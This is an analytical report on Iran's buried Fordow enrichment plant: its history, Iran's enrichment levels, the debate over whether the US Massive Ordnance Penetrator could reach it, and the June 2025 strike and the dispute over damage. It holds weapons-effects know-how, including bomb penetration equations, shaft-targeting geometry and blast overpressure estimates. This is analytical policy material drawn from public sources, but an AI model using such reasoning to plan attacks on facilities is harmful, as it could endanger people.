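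Albright and colleagues also received several key details, including the planned output, from Israeli officials, who had an interest in the result. Even so, the drawings, photograph and draft agreement are strong evidence that Iran first designed Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium. They also cast doubt on the account that Fordow was a general-purpose shelter until it became a nuclear site in 2007, although the atomic energy organisation may well have taken it over that year. The evidence that Iran still had the same plan in 2009 is weaker, because it is mainly the inspectors' interpretation of pipes and rock.

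Iran's changing declarations about Fordow's purpose did little to help its case. It first told the IAEA that the plant would enrich uranium to 5% in 16 cascades. In 2010 it halved the planned number of cascades and set aside one of the plant's two halls for research. In 2011 it declared that the plant would enrich uranium to 20%, and later that it would produce uranium enriched to both 20% and 3.5%.

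### The zone of immunity

Enrichment began at Fordow in December 2011, when Israel's leaders were already warning that time was running out to stop it. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, called the danger a "zone of immunity". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as saying that Iran, by accumulating uranium, centrifuges, sites and "better protection", would reach a point where Israel "might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation". He told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about the programme, because Iran was spreading it "over many more sites", according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*.

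Israel and the United States would reach that point at different times, because only the United States had bombs with any chance of reaching Fordow and aircraft able to carry them. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute, quotes Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, telling Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye", but the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". This difference gave Israel a reason to act early, because if it waited for sanctions to work and they failed, it would have to trust the United States to attack on its behalf.

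RUSI argued that the idea was too vague to set a deadline, because Barak had not said how long a delay would make an attack a success. There was also not much evidence that Iran was making Fordow harder to bomb, so the mountain's protection could not explain why the deadline was approaching. But Iran was adding centrifuges. By August 2012 the plant held 2,140, twice as many as in May, although Iran was not running the new ones. More centrifuges would shorten the time needed to make enough uranium for a bomb. By this reasoning, Iran would be safe from attack only if it could finish before anyone detected the attempt and responded. In 2012 making the uranium would have taken months, and inspectors visited often.

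The warnings also had a political motive. According to *Restraining an Ally*, Israel deliberately encouraged the belief that it was about to attack, hoping to get a firm US promise to use force if necessary. Even so, Barak was right that Fordow protected Iran much better against Israel than against the United States, which dropped the heavy bombs there in June 2025.

### From the 2015 limits to 60%

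By early 2014 Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, and 696 of them were enriching uranium to 20%. The 2015 nuclear deal stopped the enrichment for as long as Iran complied, but left the tunnels and some of the centrifuges in place. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 1,044 IR-1s there, in six cascades, and no uranium. Two cascades would make stable isotopes for medicine and industry, and the other four would stand idle.

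Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, after the United States left the deal. It returned to 20% enrichment in January 2021 and began producing uranium enriched to 60% there in November 2022. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at the product sampling point. Iran had changed the connection between two IR-6 cascades without telling the IAEA, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). The particles show that the cascades reached 83.7% at least briefly, but not that Iran collected uranium at that level.

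In 2024 Iran began filling the other half of the plant with IR-6s. On 5 December it also began feeding 20% uranium, instead of 5%, into the two cascades that made 60% uranium. Other machines had already done much of the separation, so the two cascades could produce far more. Monthly production rose almost sevenfold, to 31.9 kg, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025).

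The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, describes the plant shortly before the war. Six cascades with up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges were enriching uranium from 5% to 20%. Two cascades with up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges were enriching it from 20% to 60%, and five more with up to 870 IR-6s were enriching natural uranium to 5%. Iran had installed another three IR-6 cascades but had not begun preparing them to enrich. From 8 February to 16 May, Fordow produced 166.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, which contains about 113 kg of uranium. This was nine-tenths of Iran's output at that level.

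Iran could not have kept up this pace for long. Fordow used 560 kg of 20% hexafluoride in those three months and made only 68 kg. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows that Iran's stock of 20% uranium fell by 90 kg in the four weeks before the war, to 184 kg. At that rate the stock would have run out in about eight weeks. This is probably why Iran said in a letter of 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, that it would start making 20% uranium in the newer half of the plant and replace the old IR-1s with IR-6s.

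By June 2025 Iran was much closer to what RUSI had thought implausible in 2012. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, estimated that month that Fordow could probably make enough 90% enriched uranium for one weapon in five to six days. Inspectors last entered the plant on 10 June. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), the IAEA still could not report on the condition of Iran's centrifuges a year later.

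### What burial cost Iran

Iran gave up a lot of enrichment capacity by building under a mountain. Fordow has a twentieth of the floor area of the underground plant at Natanz, and its 2009 design had room for about 6% as many centrifuges. Better machines later recovered some of the loss. At Goldston's figure of 912 SWU a year for an IR-6 cascade, the machines at Fordow in May 2025 could have done about 9,700 SWU a year with every cascade running, compared with 1,700 for the original plan. Replacing the last IR-1s with IR-6s would have raised this to about 14,600 without more excavation.

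Even that is only about a seventh of what a large power reactor needs. The hall's small size was much less of a limit for weapons. Goldston's figure for raising Iran's whole stock of 60% uranium to weapons-grade is 564 SWU, which Fordow as it stood in May 2025 could have supplied in about three weeks.

It is harder to measure how much time building underground added. Fordow began enriching about nine years after construction first started in 2002, and five years after work resumed in 2006. The Amad Plan had set March 2004 as its completion date. Natanz, with its shallow halls, was under construction by 2002 and didn't start up until February 2007, so much of the wait at Fordow had little to do with tunneling. Albright and colleagues attribute the delay to an overambitious schedule, the US invasion of Iraq and the IAEA inspections that began in 2003. Satellite images from June 2004 and March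 2005 show almost no progress on the tunnels. When inspectors arrived in 2009, the halls were built and much of the piping was in place, but Iran had not yet brought in any centrifuges.

Burial also left the plant dependent on six entrances. An attacker has to close all six to seal it, and Iran can get back in by reopening one that still connects to the halls.

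## Whether a conventional bomb could reach Fordow

In 2009, the year the United States exposed Fordow, an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, began studying photographs and secret intelligence about the site. It was a large construction project in the mountains of Iran. A colleague soon joined the officer, and the two studied it for about 15 years. They realised that no American weapon could reach deep enough to destroy what was inside. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this account after the June 2025 strikes, according to Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*.

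The Pentagon's conventional weapon for reaching Fordow was the MOP. On 21 June 2025, the day before the United States first used it in combat, experts still disagreed about whether it could wreck a plant under 80 metres of rock. They disagreed about how far a steel bomb can travel through a mountain and how much damage would count as success.

### How a bomb gets through rock

A penetrating bomb has much more steel and less explosive than an ordinary bomb of the same weight. Ryan Brobst, a munitions analyst at FDD, said in Michigan Public's *The U.S. could use 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran* (2025) that the hardened casing lets it dig into the ground "kind of like a drill". Unlike a drill, it has no motor, so it crushes rock and pushes it aside using only the energy of its fall, and stops when that energy runs out.

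Nobody can calculate the stopping distance exactly, so engineers fit equations to the results of test shots. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives the version used at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that began studying penetrators in 1960. For all but slow impacts, it has this form:

D ∝ S · N · (W/A)^0.7 · (V − 100)

D is the length of the bomb's path through the ground, and ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the impact speed in feet per second, and W/A is the bomb's weight divided by its cross-sectional area. N describes the shape of the nose, and S describes how easily the ground gives way.

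A faster bomb goes deeper, roughly in proportion to its speed. A heavy, narrow bomb also goes deeper, because it has more momentum behind each square centimetre of rock. Doubling the weight per unit of area adds about 60% to the depth, which is why penetrators are long and thin. The ground usually makes the biggest difference. Young gives S as 10 to 20 for moist clay, 5 for hard soil and 1 for fairly soft concrete, so a bomb would go five times as far through the hard soil as through the concrete. In rock, S falls as the stone gets stronger and rises if the stone is cracked.

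Designers cannot keep adding speed and weight. The equation assumes that the bomb stays in one piece, and Young notes that in hard ground the need to stay intact probably sets the highest usable speed. A heavier bomb of the same width also has to be longer, which makes it easier to bend, and an aircraft has to be able to carry it. The explosive must survive the impact without going off, and the fuze must survive it and fire at the right moment. If the fuze fires too early, the explosion is too shallow, and if it fires too late, the bomb may already have passed through the hall and into the floor.

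Mountains add further problems. Cracks weaken the rock, which helps a bomb go deeper, but Young warns that they may affect the bomb's path and survival even more than its depth. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley geophysicist who worked on a 2005 National Academies study of penetrating weapons, says in NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025) that fractures and gaps can deflect the bomb and disperse its blast. On a slope, one side of the nose hits the rock first, which pushes the bomb off course and strains the casing. Layers of different rock slow the bomb by different amounts, so Young calculates its path one layer at a time.

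All this makes predictions for rock unreliable, especially when the United States has to describe rock inside an Iranian military base. Young estimates that S can be wrong by 20% when the data are very good, and by as much as 100% when they are little more than a guess. Two geologists describing the same rock can differ by as much as all the equations' other errors combined.

### The MOP and its tests

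The MOP is about six metres long and 80 centimetres wide. It weighs 13.6 tonnes, of which about 2.4 tonnes are explosive and most of the rest is steel. The B-2 stealth bomber is the only aircraft designed to drop it, and can carry two. The bomb's speed gets it into the rock, but the explosive has to do most of the damage to anything beyond the bomb's path. Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* estimates that the bomb lands faster than the speed of sound, with 800 to 900 megajoules of kinetic energy. By the magazine's figures, the explosive releases at least 14 times as much, although the article attributes much of the bomb's destructive effect to its "kinetic punch".

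The MOP is older than the two DTRA officers' assignment to study Fordow, so Caine's account that they set out to develop it after studying the site can be only partly right. DTRA and the Air Force started the programme in 2004 and flight-tested the bomb from 2008 to 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. RFE/RL (2025) quotes a 2007 DTRA article that already describes the bomb as a weapon against bunkers and tunnels.

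Fordow may still have been a reason to hurry. On 8 July 2009, eleven weeks before Barack Obama announced the plant's existence, the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move about $68 million to the programme. It wanted the first four bombs ready for the B-2 by July 2010 and cited an "urgent operational need", according to Small Wars Journal's *It's a mess -- hurry and get a MOP* (2009). When it made the request, US intelligence had been confident for months that Fordow was a centrifuge plant. The Air Force ordered 20 bombs for $314 million and began receiving them in September 2011, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported.

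In January 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Pentagon war planners had concluded the new bomb, the MOP, could not yet destroy Iran's best-protected sites. They were particularly worried about bunkers under mountains, such as Fordow. Entous and Barnes, in *Pentagon Seeks Mightier Bomb vs. Iran*, based this on US officials who described initial tests. The Pentagon wanted another $82 million to improve the bomb, according to a passage of the article reprinted in Truthdig's *Note to Iran*. Defence officials argued in the article that the bomb could already do enough damage to be useful.

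The Pentagon then redesigned the bomb with Fordow in mind. B-2s dropped test versions in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and four more in 2017 to check a further upgrade. Gary Stradling, a former division head at DTRA, has posted a photograph of himself beside a MOP crater on a mountain top at the White Sands test range in New Mexico, according to The War Zone's *Los Alamos Scientist's Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator*. Caine said the developers had carried out hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-size bombs on "extremely realistic targets".

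DTRA officials were more careful when reporters questioned them in July 2025. "Obviously, we did not build Fordo in the United States and test it," one said in the Department of Defense's *Senior Defense Officials Discuss the Iran Nuclear Facilities Bombing*. The agency had built what she called a "threat-representative" test site and used the results in computer models. The bomb had achieved its goals in every such test, but when asked, the official would not say that the targets were equivalent to Fordow. These answers show that the MOP passed DTRA's own tests, but not that it had ever penetrated 80 metres of mountain.

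One improvement, a "smart" fuze, was still unfinished. It counts the layers the bomb passes through and detects when the bomb enters a hollow space. This helps when the attacker does not know exactly how deep the hall is, but not if the bomb stops in solid rock above it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that the MOP programme had missed planned tests of its upgrade in 2021 and 2022, partly because DTRA had trouble getting the underground targets built. Construction began only in the 2025 financial year. The officials would not say which fuzes the United States used at Fordow.

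### Sixty metres of what?

Before the strike, the MOP was usually said to penetrate 200 feet, or about 60 metres. That depth means little unless the material is specified, and published accounts often didn't specify it.

| Published depth | Material assumed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | Silty clay | NPR's calculation |
| Up to 60 metres | None stated, only "underground" | Air Force officials, in Entous and Barnes |
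| 60 metres | Concrete or bedrock with a strength of 5,000 pounds per square inch | A 2012 congressional briefing, in Scientific American |
| 7.9 metres | Medium-strength rock | NPR's calculation |

NPR published its calculation three days after the strike, but it used an equation from the 2005 National Academies study, so anyone could have done the same calculation beforehand. The equation depends on the same kinds of variables as Young's.

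The figures of 60 metres for concrete and 7.9 metres for rock are very hard to reconcile. Concrete of 5,000 pounds per square inch is about as strong as a parking garage floor, and many rocks are stronger. But in Young's equation, depth falls only slowly as strength rises, so rock four times as strong reduces it by about a third. The rock would have to be hundreds of times stronger than the concrete to explain the whole difference, and no rock is that strong. More likely, 60 metres was an upper limit for softer ground that someone later applied to concrete. It would then fit well with NPR's figure of 80 metres in clay.

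One MOP that could reach 60 metres would still stop 20 to 30 metres short of Fordow's halls, if they lie 80 to 90 metres down. If NPR's figure for rock is about right, the bomb would get only a tenth of the way. It may have gone deeper in classified tests than the equation predicts, but it would still stop far above the halls even if the equation were off by 100%, the worst error Young expects.

The gap looked smaller in 2012 because Entous and Barnes described the mountain above the plant as at least 200 feet tall, equal to the bomb's advertised reach. But in June 2025 Grossi, who had visited Fordow, suggested that there might be more facilities as much as half a mile (about 800 metres) underground, according to CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*. That depth would be ten times the usual estimate and beyond the reach of any bomb.

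Jeanloz says a main conclusion of the 2005 study was that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than penetrating to the same depth. Builders can dig a tunnel as deep as they are willing to go, but a bomb has to fit in an aircraft. Iran has since dug deeper at Pickaxe Mountain, and the US Air Force has ordered the design of a successor to the MOP, according to The EurAsian Times.

### Several bombs on one spot

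An attacker can go deeper by dropping more than one bomb on the same point. The first breaks up the rock, and the next starts from the bottom of the hole or passes through rubble. RUSI argued before the strike that even the MOP would probably need several hits on one aiming point to have a good chance of getting into the plant. The Times' *How US military could destroy Iran's Fordow nuclear site* (2025) quotes a similar view from a military conference in London, that one MOP "probably wouldn't do it" and an attacker would want several, launched together.

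Young's report gives the idea some support. It lists an S of 2 to 4 for rock rubble and about 1 for concrete, so a bomb should go considerably further through broken rock than through solid rock. Accuracy may not have been a serious problem either, since CSIS thought the MOP was precise enough to hit the same target repeatedly.

It is less clear how much depth each extra bomb would add. Debris can fall back into the hole, and a bomb that hits loose blocks at an angle may veer off the previous bomb's path. The equation can't predict this because it assumes a stable path. The stock of bombs was also limited, to about 20 according to CSIS or a few dozen according to Scientific American. Repeated hits would be a good plan if one bomb could get most of the way to the hall, but not if each got only a few metres further than the last.

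### Shaking the hall without breaching it

A bomb can damage what is inside a hall without entering it. When it explodes in solid rock, it crushes the stone around it, cracks the stone further out and sends a shock wave through the rest. Jeanloz points out that the shock weakens quickly as it spreads, and he thinks Fordow's position under the mountain's ridge probably gave it the most protection available there.

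Tunnels also withstand shock well. *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"*, a technical paper on nuclear bunker-busters, explains that a tunnel's walls flex and recover over a considerable range of pressures. According to the paper, a well-designed structure fails only when its material does, and shock absorbers can protect fragile equipment. If tunnels can survive some of the shock from a nuclear weapon, a conventional bomb that stops well short of the hall is unlikely to bring the roof down.

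Spinning centrifuges are far more fragile than the tunnel around them, so ground shock was probably the best reason to expect the MOP to do serious damage at Fordow. That reasoning depended on the centrifuges running at the time and on how well Iran had mounted them. Shock would do much less damage to uranium stored in steel containers.

The US government may have been relying on this effect. At the July briefing, a *Guardian* reporter asked whether DTRA had expected the bombs to destroy the whole facility or only to wreck the centrifuges with shock waves. The official refused to describe the agency's analysis.

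### What Israel could do alone

Israel had no bomb that could get near the halls. Its best penetrators, both carried by its F-15I fighters, were the 5,000-pound GBU-28, a sixth of the MOP's weight, and the smaller BLU-109. CSIS judged that these bombs could hit the entrances and lightly buried ventilation systems but probably could not destroy the plant. Some reports said Israel used the GBU-28 against Fordow in the first days of the war, apparently without major damage.

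Israel could have achieved functional defeat by attacking the entrances, but only for as long as it was willing to watch the site and bomb it again whenever repairs progressed. The Washington Examiner's *US 'bunker-buster' bombs might not be enough to destroy Iran's nuclear program* mentions repeated smaller strikes as one of Israel's few options without American help.

Israel could also have attacked the power supply. Scientific American says that Israel could destroy power sources and collapse entrances "while uranium continues to be enriched below". That is hard to reconcile with Natanz, where enrichment had just stopped when Israel cut the power. Fordow could have kept enriching only if it had enough protected power inside the mountain. CSIS took the possibility of a power cut more seriously and listed it first among the forms of sabotage that might disable Fordow. A sudden power cut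 might have broken many centrifuges, but Iran would still have had an intact hall for new ones.

A commando raid would have avoided the problem of depth, because soldiers who fight their way through a tunnel can place explosives next to the centrifuges. Israel had planned to fly commandos to Fordow by helicopter to blow up the plant from inside. CSIS says that Israel briefed Obama administration officials on this plan and reportedly rehearsed such a mission. CSIS rated sabotage in general as having a "high likelihood of success", citing Israel's record, but that record consists mostly of cyberattacks, assassinations and hidden explosives. A raid would have meant an open assault on a Revolutionary Guard base far from Israel, and CSIS acknowledged that the troops might fail to get in or to destroy the whole plant. Trump dismissed the idea, according to *Trump caution on US involvement linked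 to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb* (2025), a *Guardian* report in The Irish Times.

Israel therefore wanted the United States to drop the MOP. Giving Israel the bomb would not have been enough, because Israel had no B-2 to carry it. By early 2012 the United States had not given the MOP to any other country. That July, the US Congress passed a law with a non-binding provision favouring faster sales of bunker-busters and other arms to Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*. A month later, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that an Israeli attack would be ineffective, as openDemocracy recounts.

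The MOP was also supposed to persuade Israel to wait. Entous and Barnes report in *Pentagon Redesigns "Bunker Buster" Bomb to Combat Iran* that American officials showed Israeli leaders a secret video of an earlier version hitting its target and explained the improvements made since. If Israel believed that the United States could destroy Fordow later, it had less reason to attack before Iran entered Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity". The US government therefore had a motive to sound confident about the bomb even if its engineers had doubts.

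In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran before asking the United States for help. On 16 June, three days into the war, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted reports that Israel might have asked the United States to join an operation against Fordow. A later edition of its report says that Israel may have wanted specific American bunker-busters and aircraft.

### The nuclear alternative

Some US officials thought only a nuclear weapon would be certain to work. In 2012 a former senior official told the *Wall Street Journal* that a tactical nuclear weapon, which has a relatively small yield, might be the only military option for destroying Fordow.

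Rock also limits nuclear weapons. After the September 2001 attacks, the George W. Bush administration studied a nuclear bomb, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, that would penetrate the ground and crush tunnels with its shock wave. According to NPR, scientists found no way to get it nearly deep enough to contain the blast and fallout. Opposition in Congress ended the programme by 2005, although Congress has since funded a prototype of a new nuclear bunker-buster, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*.

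CSIS considered whether Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, could use a small one. It compared the MOP's explosive power, which it put at about 2 tons of TNT, with the 10 tons of the Davy Crockett, the smallest American nuclear weapon. This comparison makes the option look easier than it is, because an explosion's damage radius usually grows with the cube root of its energy, so five times the power extends the reach by only about 70%. A larger weapon would do more damage, but any government that used one would be the first to use a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and would risk spreading fallout near Qom.

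### The doubts of June 2025

Pentagon officials had been arguing about whether the MOP would work against Fordow since the start of Trump's second term, according to the *Guardian* report in The Irish Times. The report cited two defence officials who had received a briefing based on DTRA's assessments. They were told that even several MOPs would not penetrate deeply enough and would only collapse tunnels and bury the plant under rubble. According to the briefing, to destroy Fordow completely, the United States would have to soften the ground with conventional bombs and then drop a tactical nuclear weapon from a B-2. Trump was not considering a nuclear strike, and neither his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, nor Caine raised the option with him.

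Trump's advisers gave him a more hopeful account, telling him that the MOP would effectively eliminate Fordow, but he did not seem fully convinced. He suggested to defence officials that a strike made sense only if the bomb was guaranteed to destroy the plant, and he held off to see whether the threat would bring Iran to negotiate.

The two accounts may have described much the same result, a plant put out of action but not physically destroyed, even though they seem to conflict. Whether an official called that eliminating Fordow or a failure could depend on whether the goal was to stop the plant working or to leave nothing to dig out. Both accounts could have relied on the same DTRA models, which remain secret.

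Estimates of the delay also varied. The *Guardian* report said that MOPs would probably set back Iran's ability to get weapons-grade uranium by up to a few years. Randy Manner, a retired general and former deputy director of DTRA, expected "six months to a year" and said that Iran could rebuild Fordow quickly: "It would not be a one and done." Neither estimate could be reliable unless the forecaster knew what would happen to the uranium already enriched to 60%. CSIS noted that Iran was believed to keep this stockpile at Isfahan, where bombs dropped on Fordow could not damage it.

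Supporters of a strike had a good argument for striking in June. A B-2 carrying a MOP needs control of the air and a reliable GPS signal, and Israel said it already had air superiority over Iran. Fordow was also making most of Iran's 60% uranium. CSIS called the MOP the best conventional option and thought it could deliver a decisive setback, but accepted that it might not destroy the plant. Advocates of bombing had argued since at least 2012 that even a delay of a few years could be worthwhile if it gave other efforts time to stop the programme.

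Opponents worried about how Iran would respond to a partly successful strike. One expert told the Washington Examiner that leaving the programme only partly disabled "gives Iran every incentive to run for a bomb". A strike would also expose American troops and embassies to retaliation. These objections would apply even if the MOP worked fairly well, because a strike that wrecked the plant but left Iran with its uranium and experts could give it the same incentive.

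On the public evidence, nobody could give Trump the guarantee he had asked for. DTRA had never tested the bomb against the rock at Fordow, and the published equations suggested that one MOP would stop far short of the halls. Early on 22 June, Iranian time, American B-2s dropped twelve MOPs on the mountain.

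## The strike on Fordow and the dispute over the damage

The United States aimed its bombs at two ventilation shafts at Fordow, where Iran had already cut through the mountain, rather than trying to break through 80 metres of solid rock. US officials claim that the bombs wrecked the plant. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, were much less sure in a report that leaked two days after the strike, and no inspector has been inside since. The dispute has lasted partly because people have been answering different questions: whether the bombs broke into the halls, whether the centrifuges still work, and how much time Iran's whole programme lost.

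### The attack on 22 June 2025

By 22 June Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days. It had weakened Iran's air defences enough to claim control of the sky, which made the flight much safer for American bombers. It had also attacked Fordow, with little effect. The IAEA saw no damage there after the first Israeli attack, and a later one reportedly caused a minor earthquake but no recorded damage, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Israeli strikes cause minimal damage to Iran's nuclear sites*. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, admitted only slight damage and said Iran had expected an attack and had already moved "a substantial amount of equipment and materials offsite".

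Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew east from Missouri to Iran while others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. Trump said that American F-35 and F-22 fighters also entered Iranian airspace to draw out surface-to-air missiles, but that Iran launched none. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan between 2:10 and 2:35 a.m. Iranian time. A US official told the Associated Press that the bombers dropped twelve MOPs on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. A B-2 carries two of these bombs, so six of the seven aircraft attacked Fordow. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan.

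General Caine said that Iran's fighters did not fly and that its missile systems apparently did not detect the bombers, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. The public evidence does not show how much stealth, the decoys and Israel's nine days of bombing each contributed to this. An attacker without those advantages would have found it much harder to get six bombers over the mountain.

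The attack also used up much of the American stock of MOPs. If the United States had about 20, as CSIS estimated beforehand, it had about six left and could not have repeated the attack on the same scale until it received more.

### Twelve bombs, two shafts and six holes

The two American officers who studied Fordow for 15 years examined its vent and exhaust shafts, geology, electrical system, and every piece of equipment that went in or out. Caine described their work and the resulting attack plan at a Pentagon briefing on 26 June, which appears in CNN's *Interview with Sen. Tim Kaine (D-VA)* (2025).

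Iran had also recognised that the shafts were a weak point and tried to cover them with concrete in the days before the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* also reports that Iran reinforced them with concrete pads before 22 June. Satellite images showed trucks at Fordow two days before the attack, and reporters asked whether they had come to remove uranium. Trump replied that they belonged to concrete workers covering the tops of the shafts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says*.

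A concrete cap makes a ventilation shaft harder to enter, but it also blocks the airflow. Iran may have accepted poorer ventilation to protect the halls, or it may already have stopped the plant, but no published source shows which.

Caine said the Americans knew the caps' dimensions and planned for them. Six bombs fell at each of the two shafts. The first was meant to knock off the cap. The next four were meant to enter the main shaft, travel down at more than 1,000 feet (300 metres) per second and explode in the "mission space", the military's term for the area it wanted to wreck. The sixth was a reserve in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed.

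The planners gave each bomb its own impact angle, heading and fuze setting. Small errors would have mattered. At 300 metres per second, a bomb covers 80 metres in about a quarter of a second, so if its fuze fired a hundredth of a second late, it would explode three metres too deep. The bomb also has to line up with the shaft. Suppose, for illustration, that the shaft were straight and three metres wide. A bomb 80 centimetres wide would have 2.2 metres to spare. Over 80 metres of depth, it would hit the wall if its path were more than about 1.6 degrees out of line with the shaft. It might then glance off the lining and continue, or bury itself in the rock beside the shaft.

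After the attack, satellite images showed six holes on the mountain, in two groups of three. Many observers took them for six impact points. That would have meant two bombs per hole, like the "double tap" that Albright and Faragasso suggested for Natanz. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rejected this explanation at the briefing, saying that the three holes in each group were vents Iran had built and that the bombs went down the middle one (CNN, *Pentagon Press Briefing; News on Iran Strikes*, 2025).

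This reconciles the numbers, because six bombs at each of two groups of three openings makes twelve bombs and six holes. Two bombs in each of six holes would also make twelve, so the numbers fit either account. But Caine showed a picture, which he dated to June 2008, of a main exhaust shaft with a smaller ventilation shaft on either side. If three openings were there 17 years before the strike, the holes are much more likely to be vents than bomb strikes.

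The Pentagon's account leaves some details unclear. Hegseth said five bombs followed the first down the central shaft, while Caine said four were assigned to it and the last was a reserve. The reserve probably went down the shaft too once the others had worked, since Caine also said all six bombs at each vent went where the planners intended. Neither man explained why the two side vents were open afterwards if no bomb hit them. One cap may have covered all three shafts, or the blast from below may have opened the side vents.

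Aiming at a shaft largely avoids the objection that a MOP cannot get through enough rock, because a bomb falling down an open shaft has to get through only the cap and any debris. The depth of the mountain then matters much less than whether the shaft leads straight to the halls, and the Pentagon has not published the shaft's route.

### How blast can wreck centrifuges and leave the hall standing

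Caine said a bomb does damage by blast, fragments and overpressure, which is air pressure above normal. At Fordow he expected most of the damage to come from blast and overpressure "ripping through the open tunnels". The bombs could have done this damage without bringing down the roof.

An explosion is much more dangerous in a tunnel than in the open. Outdoors, the blast spreads in every direction, so when it travels twice as far it fills about eight times the volume. In a straight tunnel it can spread only along the passage, so it fills only twice the volume. The pressure therefore falls much more slowly, and the blast can reflect off the walls and travel around corners.

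A rough calculation shows how much pressure could build up. If an explosion heats the air in a closed space, the lasting rise in pressure is about

ΔP = 0.4 × E / V

where E is the energy that reaches the air, V is the volume of the space, and 0.4 is a constant for air. By Scientific American's figures, the explosive in one MOP releases about 12 billion joules. CSIS put Fordow's area at about 5,000 square metres. If the tunnels are on average six metres high, which is an assumption, they hold 30,000 cubic metres of air. One bomb's full energy would then raise the pressure by 160,000 pascals, or about 1.6 times normal atmospheric pressure.

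The real figure for one bomb would be lower, because some of the energy would break rock and heat the walls, and much of the hot gas would escape back up the shaft. But even a tenth of the energy would put 1.6 tonnes of force on each square metre, and the planners sent at least four bombs down each shaft. The first pulse of pressure would also be far stronger near the bottom of the shaft than the average for the whole plant.

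Another one or two atmospheres of pressure from inside would be unlikely to bring down a sound tunnel, because the 80 metres of rock above already presses down with about 20 times atmospheric pressure. The equipment is more vulnerable. A blast can tear pipes from their mountings, throw loose objects and knock over rows of centrifuges. A broken pipe or casing also lets air into the vacuum around a rotor, and a rotor spinning at hundreds of metres per second cannot run for long in air. The damage could then spread through a cascade to machines that the blast had not damaged.

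Iran's engineers had planned blast traps for the entrances. If they also fitted blast valves or heavy doors between the shafts and the halls, the pressure on the centrifuges could have been much lower than calculated. It would also have been lower in a hall far from the shafts.

The American damage estimate came from similar reasoning, done with far better models and secret information about the plant. Caine said most of the damage the military had assessed was "based on our extensive modeling". At the briefing he showed a video of a MOP test and said there was none from Fordow because "nobody was down inside the target".

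### What officials and analysts claimed

A battle damage assessment is a military or intelligence judgement of what an attack did, graded by confidence and revised as evidence arrives. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, described three levels on CNN after the briefing. The first relies mainly on images from about the first 24 hours. The second establishes whether the weapons worked as intended. The third combines information from every source and, for a nuclear site, also needs specialists from the US Department of Energy. McGurk thought Caine had just presented a second-level assessment and that the third would take time.

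Caine said that the bombs were built and loaded properly and released at the right speed, and that they reached their aim points and exploded. He said the joint force does not "grade our own homework" and leaves the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

Hegseth called the early, leaked DIA report a "restrike report", which the military uses to decide whether to bomb a target again. According to Ynetnews' *Hegseth calls ‘highly successful’ Iran strike one of ‘most complex operations’*, the report found that Fordow was probably out of action temporarily, many centrifuges appeared largely intact, and most of the damage was above ground. The DIA used intelligence gathered within 24 hours and did not coordinate its findings with other agencies.

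Hegseth added that the DIA had low confidence in the report, expected to need weeks to collect the data, and had relied on several "linchpin assumptions", any of which could overturn the conclusion if wrong. He also said that even in this report the DIA judged severe damage likely. CNN answered that its original story had described the report as preliminary and low-confidence. Since both sides accepted that the report was weak, they disagreed mainly about whether it was fair to publish it.

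The main public assessments were these:

| Date | Who | Evidence | Confidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Trump | None published | Certain | The attack "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment sites |
| Soon after the attack | Iranian officials | Their own access to the site | Not stated | Damage was "quite superficial" |
| 23 June | Grossi, for the IAEA | Satellite images, size of the bombs, fragility of centrifuges | Damage expected, not observed | "Very significant damage" at Fordow |
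| 24 June (leaked) | DIA | Intelligence from the first 24 hours | Low | Fordow temporarily out of action, many centrifuges largely intact; programme delayed by months |
| 25 June | CIA | Several sources, one of them "historically reliable" | Called credible; no formal grade published | Programme severely damaged; several key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild |
| 25 June | Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | "New intelligence", not described | Certain | Iran's nuclear facilities destroyed |
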